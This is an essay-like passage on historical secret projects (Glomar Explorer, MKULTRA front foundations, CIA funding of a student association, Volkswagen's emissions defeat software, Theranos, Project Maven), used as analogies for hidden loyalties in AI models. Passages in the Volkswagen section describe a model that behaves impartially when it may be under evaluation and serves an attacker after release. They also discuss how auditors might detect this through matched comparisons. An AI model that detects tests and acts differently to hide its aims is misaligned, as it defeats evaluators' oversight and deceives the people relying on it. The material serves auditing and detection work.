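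One real competitor was Deepsea Ventures, a Virginia company that hoped to open the first mine on the ocean floor. Cockburn and Ridgeway, in the *Honolulu Advertiser*, describe how its managers followed the Glomar's movements in 1974 and feared that Hughes had beaten them. That November the company claimed a patch of seabed 800 miles west of Mexico and asked Kissinger's office for diplomatic protection. Kissinger sat on the committee that supervised Azorian, so he was one of the few people who knew that Hughes was not really mining.

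Deepsea Ventures may have hurried its claim for fear of Hughes, but the CIA did not invent the interest in ocean mining. Scientists and investors had long seen potential in it, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *Secret Offshore History of the Glomar Explorer*. Deepsea Ventures also kept up its claim after the press exposed the cover. The company updated the claim in a letter dated 15 April 1975, which Eskin (1975), an official on the government's law-of-the-sea task force, circulated.

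Posing as a private business exposed the project to labor disputes. In November 1973 a strike by a marine engineers' union disrupted work on the ship at Long Beach. The weather allowed a recovery only between July and mid-September, so a long enough delay would have forced the CIA to wait another year.

The cover held when the CIA most needed it, while two Soviet vessels watched the ship almost continuously for nearly 14 days in the summer of 1974. When the Soviets asked what the ship was doing, the crew replied, "We are conducting ocean mining tests," the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports. The mission director also had crates stacked on the helicopter deck so that the Soviets could not land there.

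Soviet assumptions contributed a good deal to this success. The Soviets did not know where K-129 was, and their commanders had long thought that nobody could recover it. *The Glomar Explorer* (2012), a review in the CIA's journal, points out that the deepest previous ship salvage had been from 245 feet. The Soviet crews therefore had little reason to suspect that the miners were after a submarine three miles down.

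In early August the claw lifted the wreck partway before some of its arms broke, and much of the submarine fell back to the seabed. The ship recovered the rest. The CIA began planning a second attempt, code-named Matador, for the following summer.

### How the secret came out

The first known leak came before the ship had sailed on its mission. According to Time's *The Press*, *New York Times* reporter Seymour Hersh heard the name "Project Jennifer" in 1973, but no details. "Jennifer" was the name of the security compartment, so the information probably came, directly or indirectly, from someone who knew about the secret project. In early 1974, CIA director William Colby privately cautioned the paper not to pursue the story.

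On 5 June 1974 burglars broke into the Los Angeles headquarters of Hughes's Summa Corporation and took cash and four boxes of documents. A memo describing the secret project was missing afterwards. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* states that the thieves took a document connecting Hughes with the agency and the ship. Gizmodo, which draws on the State Department's published documents, says nobody was sure the memo had been stolen, because someone might have destroyed it before the break-in. Neither account suggests that the burglars were looking for it, so as far as anyone knows, this part of the exposure was an accident.

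In September a crewman deliberately told Lloyd Shearer, the editor of *Parade* magazine, about the submarine. That alone might have exposed the operation, but Shearer asked the Summa Corporation to confirm the story, and the company alerted Colby. Some months later Colby confirmed the basic facts to Shearer and persuaded him to keep quiet.

The attempt to recover the papers did more damage. An intermediary told the Los Angeles police that someone would return them for $500,000, but he did not mention a memo about the CIA. The CIA told the FBI that the papers might include such a memo, the FBI told the police, and the police told the intermediary. Each disclosure was deliberate and had a sensible purpose, but together they spread the secret through a police department and told a possible blackmailer what he might be holding.

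By January 1975, senior officials doubted that they could keep the secret much longer. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1975) records the Deputy Secretary of Defense saying at a 40 Committee meeting that waiting another year would be too great a security risk. The next day, Kissinger told President Ford that so many people had to be briefed on covert operations that "it is bound to leak".

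Ford approved preparations for the second mission on 6 February. The next day Colby learned that the *Los Angeles Times* was about to publish. He called the head of its parent company but could not stop the story. The short article put the submarine in the wrong ocean but revealed the essential secret, citing reports "circulating among local law enforcement officers" that Hughes had contracted with the CIA to raise a Soviet submarine.

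Colby then asked other editors and publishers not to print more, since the ship might still finish its work. Many agreed, and the fuller story stayed out of the papers for more than five weeks. Jack Anderson, a columnist and broadcaster, refused. He said Navy experts had told him that the submarine held no real secrets and that the project was a waste of public money. If so, insiders helped end the secrecy because they thought the project was not worth it. Anderson broadcast the story on 18 March, and the *New York Times* ran Hersh's detailed account on its front page the next morning.

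In June, Kissinger told Ford in a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that a Soviet tug had been at the site since 28 March and could wreck a second attempt simply by bumping the ship. Ford cancelled the mission on 16 June.

The mining story lasted a little over four years, long enough for the first mission. In these accounts, no shipbuilder or supplier worked out the truth and reported it. The secret got out through people who already knew it and through a record that somebody had left in an office. Colby could also ask editors for silence in the name of national security, and they had reason to think he meant it. A chief executive with a covert objective would probably lack that advantage.

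### The "neither confirm nor deny" reply

On 19 March the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, advised Ford to admit the bare facts, because a denial would not be plausible. Colby disagreed, because he thought an admission would put Moscow under pressure to respond. In 1960 President Eisenhower had made the U-2 crisis worse by admitting that he had sent the spy plane over the Soviet Union. Ford took Colby's advice, and the government neither confirmed nor denied the story.

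The same month, Harriet Phillippi, a reporter for *Rolling Stone*, asked for the CIA's records of Colby's appeals to the press. The Freedom of Information Act allowed an agency to release the records, reply that it had none, or withhold them under an exemption. Each of these answers would have revealed whether the records existed, so Walter Lloyd, who had managed the cover for Azorian, came up with another. The CIA told Phillippi that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, but that any such records would be secret. An agency can give that answer whether or not it has records, so the answer doesn't reveal whether they exist.

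Phillippi sued, and in 1977 the CIA released 16 documents in full and 134 in part, and acknowledged about 128,000 more. Aid and colleagues say the appeals court approved the CIA's position in 1976. Bennett says it did so in 1981, when it let the agency keep the rest of the material secret. In a related case that year, the judges concluded that the CIA either still had something to hide or didn't want its adversaries to know that it had nothing to hide.

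## Researchers and students who unknowingly worked for the CIA

The CIA misled the builders of the *Glomar Explorer* about what they were building. In two older programmes, people understood their own work but did not know that the agency was paying for it. One programme funded research on drugs and human behaviour, and the other funded an association of American students. Both resemble AI training more closely than the uranium plant at Oak Ridge does, because annotators can also read what they work on.

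### MKULTRA and its front foundations

MKULTRA was a CIA project that funded research on drugs and ways of changing behaviour from 1953 to 1964. Agency witnesses later said it began out of fear that hostile powers would use drugs against Americans. It is notorious because the CIA gave people LSD without their consent. Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the Army, died in a fall from a New York hotel window in 1953, about a week after he unknowingly took the drug at a meeting of researchers.

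Many of the scientists whose work the CIA paid for had jobs elsewhere. The best count comes from a 1977 hearing, published by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence as *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification*. The agency's director, Admiral Stansfield Turner, described newly found files that covered 149 subprojects and named 185 researchers and assistants from outside the government. He counted 80 institutions, including 44 colleges or universities and three prisons, but this figure is approximate because the types he listed add up to only 74 and Senator Edward Kennedy put the total at 86. Turner testified that most of these people and institutions had not known of the CIA's sponsorship.

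The CIA hid its role by passing money through intermediaries, some of them front foundations that looked like independent charities. Harold Wolff of Cornell's medical school ran a study group with CIA money. In 1955 he incorporated it as the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology and became its president. According to John Marks's history of the programme, which the Schaffer Library reproduces, the society became a funding mechanism under CIA control. Grant applicants saw a scholarly name and a professor in charge. The anthropologist David Price writes that some academics who took money from such fronts knew where it came from, but most did not.

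Raymond Prince, a psychiatrist who studied the Yoruba people of Nigeria, apparently did not know he was working for the CIA. According to a blog post, *The Human Ecology Program part 1*, he learned only much later that the society, by then called the Human Ecology Fund, had paid for his research.

The Senate hearing described a similar deception on a larger scale. The CIA gave $375,000 to the building fund of a private medical institution through an intermediary, so that it looked like a private donation, and nobody told the institution who the donor was. The disguise also deceived other federal officials, who matched the gift under a programme for building hospitals because it appeared private. The agency's top managers had approved the gift, and its chief lawyer had written an opinion that it was legal. Senator Richard Schweiker objected that federal construction money had helped to pay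 for facilities for experiments on Americans.

Much of the research was ordinary science that was also useful to spies. Of the 149 subprojects, 56 dealt with drugs and alcohol. The next largest group, with 23, dealt with motivation, defectors, and ways of assessing and training people. Turner told the senators that the agency still wanted to know what would motivate someone to become an American agent in a difficult situation. A psychologist could help answer that question without being told about it. The CIA also sponsored work on a knockout drug in parallel with research on painkillers for cancer patients, which would have seemed worthwhile in its own right.

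Kennedy was convinced that the National Institute of Mental Health could have sponsored much of this research legitimately. If he was right, the CIA could have obtained the science without secrecy. The secrecy hid the agency's interests and denied the researchers a chance to refuse.

### The files that escaped destruction

In January 1973 CIA staff destroyed the MKULTRA files with the approval of the director, Richard Helms. There were few files, because the agency's practice was not to record how it planned and approved tests. Senate committees investigated two years later but could not find anyone who remembered the details.

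But the agency had kept accounts of the money. The branch that ran a sensitive project normally kept its financial papers under the project's name, where they would have been destroyed with the other files in 1973. For reasons nobody could explain, the branch's budget section had instead sent seven boxes of them to a records centre outside Washington in 1970, filed as the section's own records. The staff who destroyed the files missed these boxes, and so did the staff who searched for surviving files in 1975.

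Frank Laubinger, a CIA employee, found the boxes in March 1977 while answering requests under the Freedom of Information Act. He had gone through the lists of everything the branch had in storage, including the budget section's papers, which nobody had thought worth searching. The boxes held perhaps 8,000 pages, mostly vouchers and approvals for payments. The pages contained little about the experiments, but they included the names of many researchers and institutions that earlier investigators had not known about. This precedent is encouraging for auditors, because paying outsiders for years without leaving accounts is much harder than telling staff not to write a plan down.

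### How the CIA made student leaders witting

The US National Student Association represented student governments at more than 300 colleges. In the early 1950s its officers wanted to compete abroad with the communist-dominated International Union of Students, but they had no money. One of them complained that State Department officials "just sigh and look depressed". The CIA had the same aim and had the money. By its own count, the CIA gave the Association about $3.5 million through the 1966 budget year.

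*Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), a once-secret history written for the CIA, describes the Americans who ran such groups for the agency as "witting leadership cadres" dealing with unwitting members and colleagues. The CIA turned the old English word "witting" into a status that an officer could confer on someone. *NSA's 15-Year Lie Was Finally Too Much* (Kramer, 1967) reported that the slang for people outside the secret was "not-witty".

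The Daily Beast's *Was I a CIA Spy?* reports that each year the Association's new president and international affairs vice-president were invited to a meeting. There they signed a national security agreement, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for breaking it, and then learned that much of the Association's money came from the CIA.

Karen Paget, whose husband was on the Association's staff, went through this in October 1965 and later wrote a history of the affair, *Patriotic Betrayal*. Danish (2015), in *Covert Action*, says agents took her at night to a CIA safe house in Washington and manipulated her into signing a secrecy pledge before they told her the secret. Anyone appalled by the secret had therefore already promised not to repeat it.

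However, the number of people who knew the secret grew with each annual election. If only the two top officers learned it each year, about 30 people would have known after 15 years, not counting staff, spouses and representatives abroad. The CIA tried to keep former officers close. Some joined the agency, while others worked for foundations or youth groups. According to The Daily Beast, they kept the Association within the broad limits of American interests.

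### How a few officers steered the rest

At first, case officers sometimes handed over money and said it came from an anonymous donor. The sums soon grew too large to attribute plausibly to one donor, so the CIA set up dummy foundations. The CIA's *Trial and Error*, a chapter of Warner's history, cites a Senate committee's finding on grants of more than $10,000 made between 1963 and 1966 by foundations other than the three largest (Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie). The CIA had at least partly funded nearly half of those for international activities.

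The money changed the Association because the foundations paid generously for foreign travel, exchanges and overseas representatives but gave very little for work at home. According to the CIA's *The Secret Alliance*, Warner's chapter on the Association, the international vice-president regularly had to explain this difference to puzzled colleagues. A member of the Association's supervisory board later estimated that the CIA had supplied 50% to 80% of the budget in most years. The Spectator (1967) reported that by 1965 a single CIA foundation was providing $292,000 of an $800,000 budget.

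The witting group also influenced who rose in the organisation. CIA funds helped pay for a summer seminar for promising students interested in foreign affairs. Tom Hayden, a leader of the radical Students for a Democratic Society, did not get a place at the seminar and lost two elections in the Association, though moderate students had their own reasons to vote against him. The agency could also do people favours without their knowledge. In 1951 one of its officers probably saved the Association's unwitting president, Allard Lowenstein, from being drafted during the Korean War.

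It is less clear how far the CIA controlled the agenda. In the CIA's account, its officers rarely intervened in political debates, and did so mainly when they feared that the Association would split or be taken over by extremists. Michael Wood, the Association's former chief fundraiser, described a much larger role. In *C.I.A. Role Traced in Student Group*, the reporter Wallace Turner quoted Wood's claim that agents always attended the national meetings and played a vital part in decisions.

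Both accounts come from interested parties. Warner insists that the CIA never controlled the Association, and one former officer even said the students had thought they were running the CIA. But Warner also concludes that secretly subsidising an organisation brings its interests closer to the sponsor's. The CIA probably steered the Association mostly by choosing which of the students' own plans to fund. A member who organised an exchange visit wanted to do it, and could notice only that some plans got funding more easily than others. An executive at an AI company could similarly shape a model by choosing which honest proposals get staff and computing time, without giving anyone a false reason.

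### Sherburne, Wood and *Ramparts*

Outsiders had suspected the arrangement for years. Members of Students for a Democratic Society studied the Association's annual reports and publicly concluded that it must be taking secret government money. Time reported that by 1965 many students had heard rumours of this, though they tended to suspect the State Department.

The funding network was also becoming easier to trace. From late 1957, tax-exempt foundations had to file a form listing every grant they made, and anyone could request that list from the tax authorities, which worried CIA lawyers. By the early 1960s, tax officials who knew about the CIA funding were warning the agency that computerised records and closer audits would eventually expose the payments.

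The secret first came out through a person. Philip Sherburne, who became president of the Association in 1965, had moral doubts about the CIA and wanted to end its role. Wood, his fundraiser, didn't know the CIA was involved. He found the Association oddly secretive and lax about raising money, and threatened to resign unless he got more responsibility. Wood discovered the secret by trying to do his job properly, like the engineer who looked for customers for the *Glomar Explorer*.

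Sherburne could not give Wood full authority over fundraising without letting him deal with the CIA's fronts. In March 1966, at a Washington restaurant, he broke his security oath and told Wood why. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Spying on Students* describes Wood as astounded. Sherburne meanwhile hired eight fundraisers, and by autumn the Association had raised enough to survive without the CIA. His successor, Eugene Groves, planned to end the relationship quietly.

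Wood lost his job in September 1966, when Groves cut the budget, and soon took a 50-page memo to the magazine *Ramparts*. According to the magazine, he wanted to force the Association to break with the CIA. Warner thinks Wood may simply have been taking revenge on the people who had fired him. He may have had both motives, and the memo was accurate either way. Wood had never signed the oath, so the threat that had kept the others silent for 15 years did not apply to him.

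Groves learned of the investigation on New Year's Day 1967. Three weeks later he and Sherburne pleaded unsuccessfully with Wood to retract his story. A CIA officer urged Sherburne's lawyer to advise him to deny everything, and suggested that Sherburne might be mentally unbalanced. The lawyer refused to pass on the advice. On 13 February a *New York Times* reporter at the paper's offices saw an advertisement for the coming article and telephoned Groves, who admitted the CIA funding. The State Department soon confirmed it.

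Ramparts' *National Student Association and The CIA* (March 1967) named a string of foundations. The same network also paid other groups, so reporters who followed the money from one group found the rest. The journal VQR counted more than 225 institutions that the press eventually identified as direct or indirect recipients of CIA funds, including trade unions, church councils and university research projects. The CIA had hidden its role from each group's members, but all the groups were exposed once their shared funding system became public.

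### Consent, reputation and the "no strings" defence

The deception put some unwitting students at risk. When the story was about to be published, the Association had an exchange student, Roger Pulvers, in communist Poland, and Groves tried to delay publication until he had left. The CIA had contributed scholarships of $3,000 a year to student leaders who wanted to study abroad. The Spectator's correspondent assumed that communists in the host countries denounced these students as agents. A student who didn't know who had paid for the trip could have honestly denied the charge.

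At home, six of the Association's staff lost an appeal to avoid the draft, and the tax authorities revoked its tax exemption. Some staff blamed the CIA. Warner says they were wrong and that both decisions had been in preparation for some time, although the publicity may have sped them up.

Wood objected to the lack of consent. He told a Senate committee that the government seemed to be promoting democracy abroad by undemocratic means at home. The members had elected officers to represent them, and those officers had accepted obligations that members could not know about or vote on. The effects could also be harder to identify. In *Was I a CIA Spy?*, the writer is still unsure of the answer 50 years later.

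The MKULTRA researchers faced a similar uncertainty. Kennedy told the 1977 hearing that distinguished scientists "do not know whether they were involved or not", and he wanted the CIA to inform every person and institution it had used. Turner gave the senators the names in secret but would not publish them. He said that privacy law forbade it and that exposure could embarrass people who had done nothing wrong. Both concerns were reasonable, and private letters to the people involved would have met most of them. Publishing the names would have cleared up the doubt for everyone, but it would also have publicly linked researchers to a programme known for drugging people without their consent.

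Twelve former presidents of the Association defended their work with the CIA in a public letter, saying that they had done it knowingly and had used the "utmost vigilance and independence of judgment". One of them, Dennis Shaul, said the CIA's money had come with no conditions. In a newspaper report of the time, *Ex-Pomona Student Revealed CIA Aid*, he said that the Association also took money from the Ford and Rockefeller foundations, and that he had had no more trouble with the CIA's money than with any other.

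This defence is partly convincing. An exchange visit or a sleep study can be good work whoever pays for it, and the Association criticised the Vietnam War while it was still receiving CIA money. But the 12 presidents all knew who the sponsor was, had decided that they approved, and could watch for interference. The members and junior staff had no such chance, and their leaders' willingness to make the same choice again doesn't mean that they consented. Some of those who knew were also less content than the presidents. Paget, quoted in the Hudson Institute's *War of Words*, recalled that she and her husband kept quiet even after the exposure because they feared prison.

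Within months of the scandal, the Association's membership had risen from 330 colleges to 354, and it was soon taking money from the State Department and other federal bodies, this time openly.

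## Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the German carmaker Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars in the United States contained software to cheat emissions tests. Inside the company the software had a harmless name, the "acoustic function". But the engineers known to have worked on it understood its purpose, unlike most of the scientists who took CIA money through front foundations. They kept the secret for about nine years, and it came out because people outside the company measured the cars' emissions on the road.

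### How the software recognised a test

Before a car goes on sale, a laboratory runs it on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Publishing the schedule lets any laboratory repeat the test fairly, but Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that it also lets a manufacturer program a car to behave differently during the test.

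Researchers reconstructed Volkswagen's method from the engine computer's code and from technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. It switched to test mode if all the readings were within set limits, which they usually were on the road too.

From about May 2007 the software also compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. A car that follows a fixed schedule has covered a predictable distance at any moment. For each test, the software stored two curves that put a lower and an upper bound on that distance. At time t, a distance d was consistent with the test if

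d_lower(t) ≤ d ≤ d_upper(t)

Later versions held seven such pairs of curves. When a car had gone outside every pair at least once, it could not be on any of the known tests, so the software switched to road mode.

Road mode changed the fuel injection and could change how much exhaust the engine drew back in. Recirculating exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, but it produces more soot and wears out the soot filter. According to a New York complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, but the rules required 120,000. Volkswagen later admitted that in road mode the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

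The software treated every journey as a test until it detected something that ruled out a test. Mistaking an ordinary drive for a test caused some wear, whereas mistaking a test for an ordinary drive could have exposed Volkswagen. General Motors had used a cruder way to distinguish tests from ordinary driving in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, and the Cadillacs polluted more when it was on. General Motors paid an $11 million fine.

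A secretly loyal model could follow the same rule and answer impartially whenever it might be under examination. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model capable of scheming could conceal its intentions from evaluators and pursue an attacker's aims after release. Such a model would in one respect be harder to detect than Volkswagen's software. Somebody wrote the car's test curves into code, where a person with access can find them, but a model learns its behaviour from data, so auditors have no equivalent line of code to look up.

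### Who ordered it, and who objected

The fullest official account is the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which Volkswagen signed in January 2017. It refers to the people involved by letters instead of names. Because the company agreed to the statement in a plea bargain, the individuals had no chance to contest it, but it is specific about dates and meetings.

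Volkswagen wrote in its *Diesel Issue* that it decided in 2005 to promote diesels heavily in the United States. The strictest American standard allowed only about a sixth of the nitrogen oxides that Europe's later Euro 5 standard allowed. Supervisor B, who ran engine development for the Volkswagen brand, and supervisors C and F realised that they could not build an engine that met the new limit and still attracted enough buyers. Employees working under them, and others at a Berlin engineering company that Volkswagen half owned, instead designed software to cheat the emissions test. James Liang, an engineer in Volkswagen's diesel department, later pleaded guilty to his part in the plan.

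The code seems to have come from Bosch, which made the engine computers. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of it. Carmakers adjust stored numbers, such as the test curves, for each model, and Bosch documents what each function does in diagrams. The Attorney General of Virginia's *Robert Bosch Complaint* (2019) alleges that Bosch understood Volkswagen would probably use the software illegally, but took the position that whoever chose the settings was responsible. Bosch agreed to a consent order. If the allegation is true, dividing the work gave Bosch a reason to regard the cheating as someone else's responsibility, even though Bosch was aware that it was likely.

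Some of Volkswagen's engineers objected early. On 17 May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the acoustic function was pure cycle-beating, the industry's term for cheating a test, and that it could "absolutely not be used" in that form for the American project. That autumn junior engineers, with their supervisors' support, took their objections to Supervisor B. In November employees explained the software's purpose and design to B. He decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

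After another argument in October 2007, Supervisor C, who by then ran the department, let the project continue. Six weeks later C emailed colleagues three photographs of himself with the governor of California, taken at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They could not explain the fault without explaining the cheating, so in July they briefed Supervisor A in engine development and Supervisor E in quality management. Both told them to destroy the document they had used.

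The engineers then made the software better at recognising tests by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, which stays straight during a dynamometer test. Some of them again had misgivings and asked their superiors for approval, which Supervisor A gave in April 2013. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told owners that it was an improvement. A hidden function needs repairs like any other, and each repair can increase the number of people who know about it.

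These engineers knew enough to object, but they took their objections to managers who wanted the project to continue. According to the statement, no employee told American regulators about the two modes until August 2015.

Nobody has proved that the original order came from the management board, and the supervisors described in the statement all ranked below it. *VW CEO knew of dieselgate cheat, says fired engine boss* (Taylor, 2019) reports testimony by Heinz-Jakob Neusser, a former head of engine development, that the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, ordered managers to tell the American authorities only part of the story. That would make Winterkorn responsible for some of the cover-up, but not necessarily for the software. He has repeatedly denied responsibility, and DW reports that it is unclear whether his trial, interrupted by ill health, will resume.

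### Whether the name "acoustic function" misled anyone

The name "Acoustic Function" came from Audi, which belongs to Volkswagen. According to a New York lawsuit described by Fortune (2016), Audi engineers were working in 1999 on a way to stop large diesel engines clattering at start-up. Their solution pushed emissions above the European limits, so Audi added software to defeat the emissions test. Audi used the software in European cars from 2004 to 2008, and Volkswagen's engineers adapted it for the American market in 2006.

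The name was therefore true but incomplete, like the defamation rule in the hypothetical "brand safety" guideline. The software did have something to do with engine noise, but by the time it reached American cars, the name did not describe most of what it did. Bosch's diagrams labelled the test-recognition logic the "customer-specific acoustic condition", but anyone who read one could see that the inputs included time and distance, which have no obvious bearing on noise.

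Volkswagen's staff sometimes used a plainer name for the acoustic function, "driving-situation recognition". *Gutachten zur Bewertung der "AUDI-Akustikfunktion"* (2017), an expert opinion for Germany's motor transport authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, reproduces a Volkswagen slide about emissions measures where this name is followed by "acoustic function" in quotation marks.

There is no evidence that the name deceived any engineer who worked on the software, and it certainly did not deceive the one who wrote the May 2006 email. Volkswagen also did not need the name to deceive American regulators, because it concealed the cheating from them altogether. Scientific American notes that most cars use software to adjust emissions, for example on a steep hill, so a function of this general kind would have looked routine under almost any name. The name may have reassured a manager who saw it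 in a long list and did not investigate, but nobody has identified such a manager.

The name was more useful later, as a defence. According to BusinessLIVE's *How VW culture contributed to emissions scandal* (2021), Hanno Jelden, a former senior engineer, told a German court that the function really was meant to improve the acoustics and that he "never made a secret" of it. He said the way the company had approved it was a huge mistake.

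Audi argued to the motor transport authority that its version protected the engine, citing a ticking noise from the fuel injectors, among other things. The expert concluded instead that Audi's function served to recognise the test. It came on only if the engine's fluids were between 18 and 33 °C at start-up. The European test requires the car to be between 20 and 30 °C, so the function covered the test's range with a small margin for measurement error.

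In May 2025 the German court convicted Jelden and three other former managers. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Jelden was sentenced to two years and seven months, and Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, to four and a half years. The verdicts were not yet final, and the four men saw themselves as scapegoats, according to a German market report, *Volkswagen Vz Aktie*.

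### How many people knew

In October 2015 Michael Horn, then Volkswagen's top executive in the United States, told Congress that the deception involved only "a couple of software engineers". The Christian Science Monitor's *State lawsuits allege Volkswagen diesel deception had deeper roots* contrasts this with New York's claim that dozens of employees at all levels took part.

Volkswagen's later admissions contradict Horn. They describe six supervisors who knew the software was cheating, and the engineers who designed it, objected to it and repaired it. People at Audi also knew. An engineer there wrote in a January 2008 email quoted by Green Car Reports, "We won't make it without a few dirty tricks."

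The closest thing to a count of the people who knew about the scheme comes from the cover-up. In August 2015, when an order to preserve documents was imminent, a company lawyer told engineers to check what they had, and several took this as a hint to delete it. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of files, many of which the company later recovered. That number is only a rough guide, because some of the 40 may have learned of the scheme just before it collapsed, and other people who knew may have deleted nothing.

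Criminal cases suggest a similar order of magnitude for the number of people who knew, although a charge does not prove that someone knew. *Volkswagen Vz Aktie* reports that four more cases against 31 defendants remained open in the same German court after the 2025 verdicts. *Dieselgate* (Shelton, 2026) reports that a separate trial of two former Audi bosses and two engineers was under way in April 2026. The judge in the 2025 case also said that some witnesses had deliberately given false or imprecise evidence because they had been involved, so testimony may never establish the number.

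The evidence supports the claim that "dozens" of people knew by 2015, but it supports no figure for 2006. Virginia's complaint calls the scheme "an open secret at VW", a prosecutor's phrase that seems fair for parts of the engine department. Supervisor A alone eventually oversaw about 10,000 people, and there is no sign that most of them knew.

The Volkswagen case is therefore weak evidence that people can do such work unwittingly. It is much better evidence that dozens of professionals can knowingly take part in a fraud for years without telling the authorities. They stayed quiet without the kind of secrecy oath or threat of prison that silenced the student leaders.

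### The West Virginia road tests

The people who exposed Volkswagen were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, expected diesel cars sold in the United States to be cleaner than those sold in Europe because the American rules were stricter. It commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from some of the US cars in ordinary driving.

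The university's engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They put a portable analyser in the back of each car, connected it to the exhaust pipe, and drove through Californian cities, up hills and along motorways. They also took the Passat to Seattle and back. Both Volkswagens passed the standard tests in the laboratory.

On the road, the Jetta emitted on average 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen later admitted to emissions of up to about 40 times the limit. The BMW mostly stayed at or below the limit, which made it hard to blame the other cars' results on the equipment or the roads.

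The engineers only had to drive the cars in a way that no official test did, and they needed neither an informant nor the software's code.

### From questions to admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and the engine department set up a task force to prepare answers for regulators. In April the task force told Supervisor E how large the fines could be if regulators found the software. Supervisors A, D and E decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In May an employee emailed about a meeting on the risks. Supervisor D, who by then ran engine development for the Volkswagen brand, asked him to "please treat confidentially" the issue.

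The California Air Resources Board, the state's emissions regulator, led the questioning. On 1 October 2014, Volkswagen employees told the board that driving patterns and technical problems explained the high readings. The company also offered software and hardware fixes, none of which revealed the cause. The board ran more tests and asked increasingly detailed questions.

The regulators also threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models, which it could not sell without their approval. On 18 August 2015 supervisors approved a script for keeping the software secret at a meeting with the regulators the next day. At the meeting an employee disobeyed his instructions and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer. On 3 September Supervisor D admitted that the company had installed a defeat device, the legal term for such software, but falsely implied that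 he had not known about it before. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the matter public on 18 September.

The road tests had made innocent explanations less and less believable, but Volkswagen did not admit the scheme until almost 18 months after the first results. The scheme might have lasted longer if regulators had been unable to block sales, or if that employee had followed instructions. In January 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

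### Theranos: separate departments and a shared laboratory

Theranos, a Californian company that claimed it could run many tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, tried harder than Volkswagen to keep its staff uninformed. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, kept departments apart and discouraged the engineers who built the machines from discussing problems with the chemists who developed the tests.

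Laboratory staff could still see the results, and could find that they disagreed when a sample was run twice on Theranos's machine, or once there and once on a commercial analyser. Two employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, raised this inside the company and left in 2014. Shultz contacted New York's health regulators and later spoke to John Carreyrou, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*. Cheung complained to federal regulators in 2015. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

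Separating departments could not hide the unreliable tests from people whose job was to compare results. An evaluator at an AI company could make similar comparisons by asking several versions of a model the same questions.

### What measurement can show without an insider

Road tests can show that a car behaves differently outside the laboratory, but not why. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to the University of Michigan LSA, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and on average the cars emitted more than six times the standard. These results caused much less outrage than Volkswagen's, partly because the manufacturers did not hide their software and claimed it fell under legal exemptions. A similar gap could come from fraud or from a lenient reading of the rules, and regulators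 needed documents or confessions to tell which.

Measuring emissions from one engine also does not reveal a defeat device in another. The West Virginia engineers had tested only Volkswagen's 2-litre engines. In March 2015 Audi employees told California's regulators that the 3-litre engines did not have the same problem, and the regulators approved those cars the next day. The 3-litre engines had a defeat device too, but Audi admitted this only that November, after the Environmental Protection Agency had accused it.

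Methods for finding defeat devices have since improved. Contag and colleagues built a program that searched 926 versions of engine software and found possible defeat devices in 406 of them. The ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes seven steps for testing a vehicle for suspicious settings, though it acknowledges that this is still difficult for outsiders because the devices are in complicated code.

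The West Virginia engineers also knew which gases to measure and what the legal limits were. Someone testing a model for a secret loyalty has no legal limit to test against, so they must first decide what an impartial answer would be. A matched comparison helps by asking the same question about comparable people or companies and looking for differences in the answers, much as the engineers compared the Volkswagens with the BMW. But a tester who does not know whom the model might favour could make thousands of these comparisons without including the person or company it is loyal to.

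## Google's Project Maven and its censored search engine for China

Between 2017 and 2019, Google failed to keep two projects secret from most of its staff. Both times the news came from inside the company, whereas outsiders with a portable analyser had exposed Volkswagen. In Project Maven, Google built software that helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In Dragonfly, it built a search engine that obeyed Chinese censorship rules. Neither project involved a hidden loyalty, but the people on them worked with labelled images, shared code and user data, much as people at AI companies do now.

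### The crowd workers at Figure Eight

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because, according to Common Dreams (2018), its analysts could not keep up with the footage from American drones. It wanted software to pick out vehicles and other objects in the footage. Such software learns from examples, so people first have to mark the objects in many images.

In October 2017, shortly after signing its contract, Google sent raw images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight. The Intercept (2019) obtained emails about the work and describes the pictures as satellite images made with wide-area motion imagery, a technique for recording a large area at once. The company ran a website where people around the world signed up for very small paid tasks. These workers marked the parts of each image so that Google's software could learn to tell buildings, trees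 and other objects apart. The Pentagon wanted its officials to be able to click on a building and see everything associated with it, including people and vehicles.

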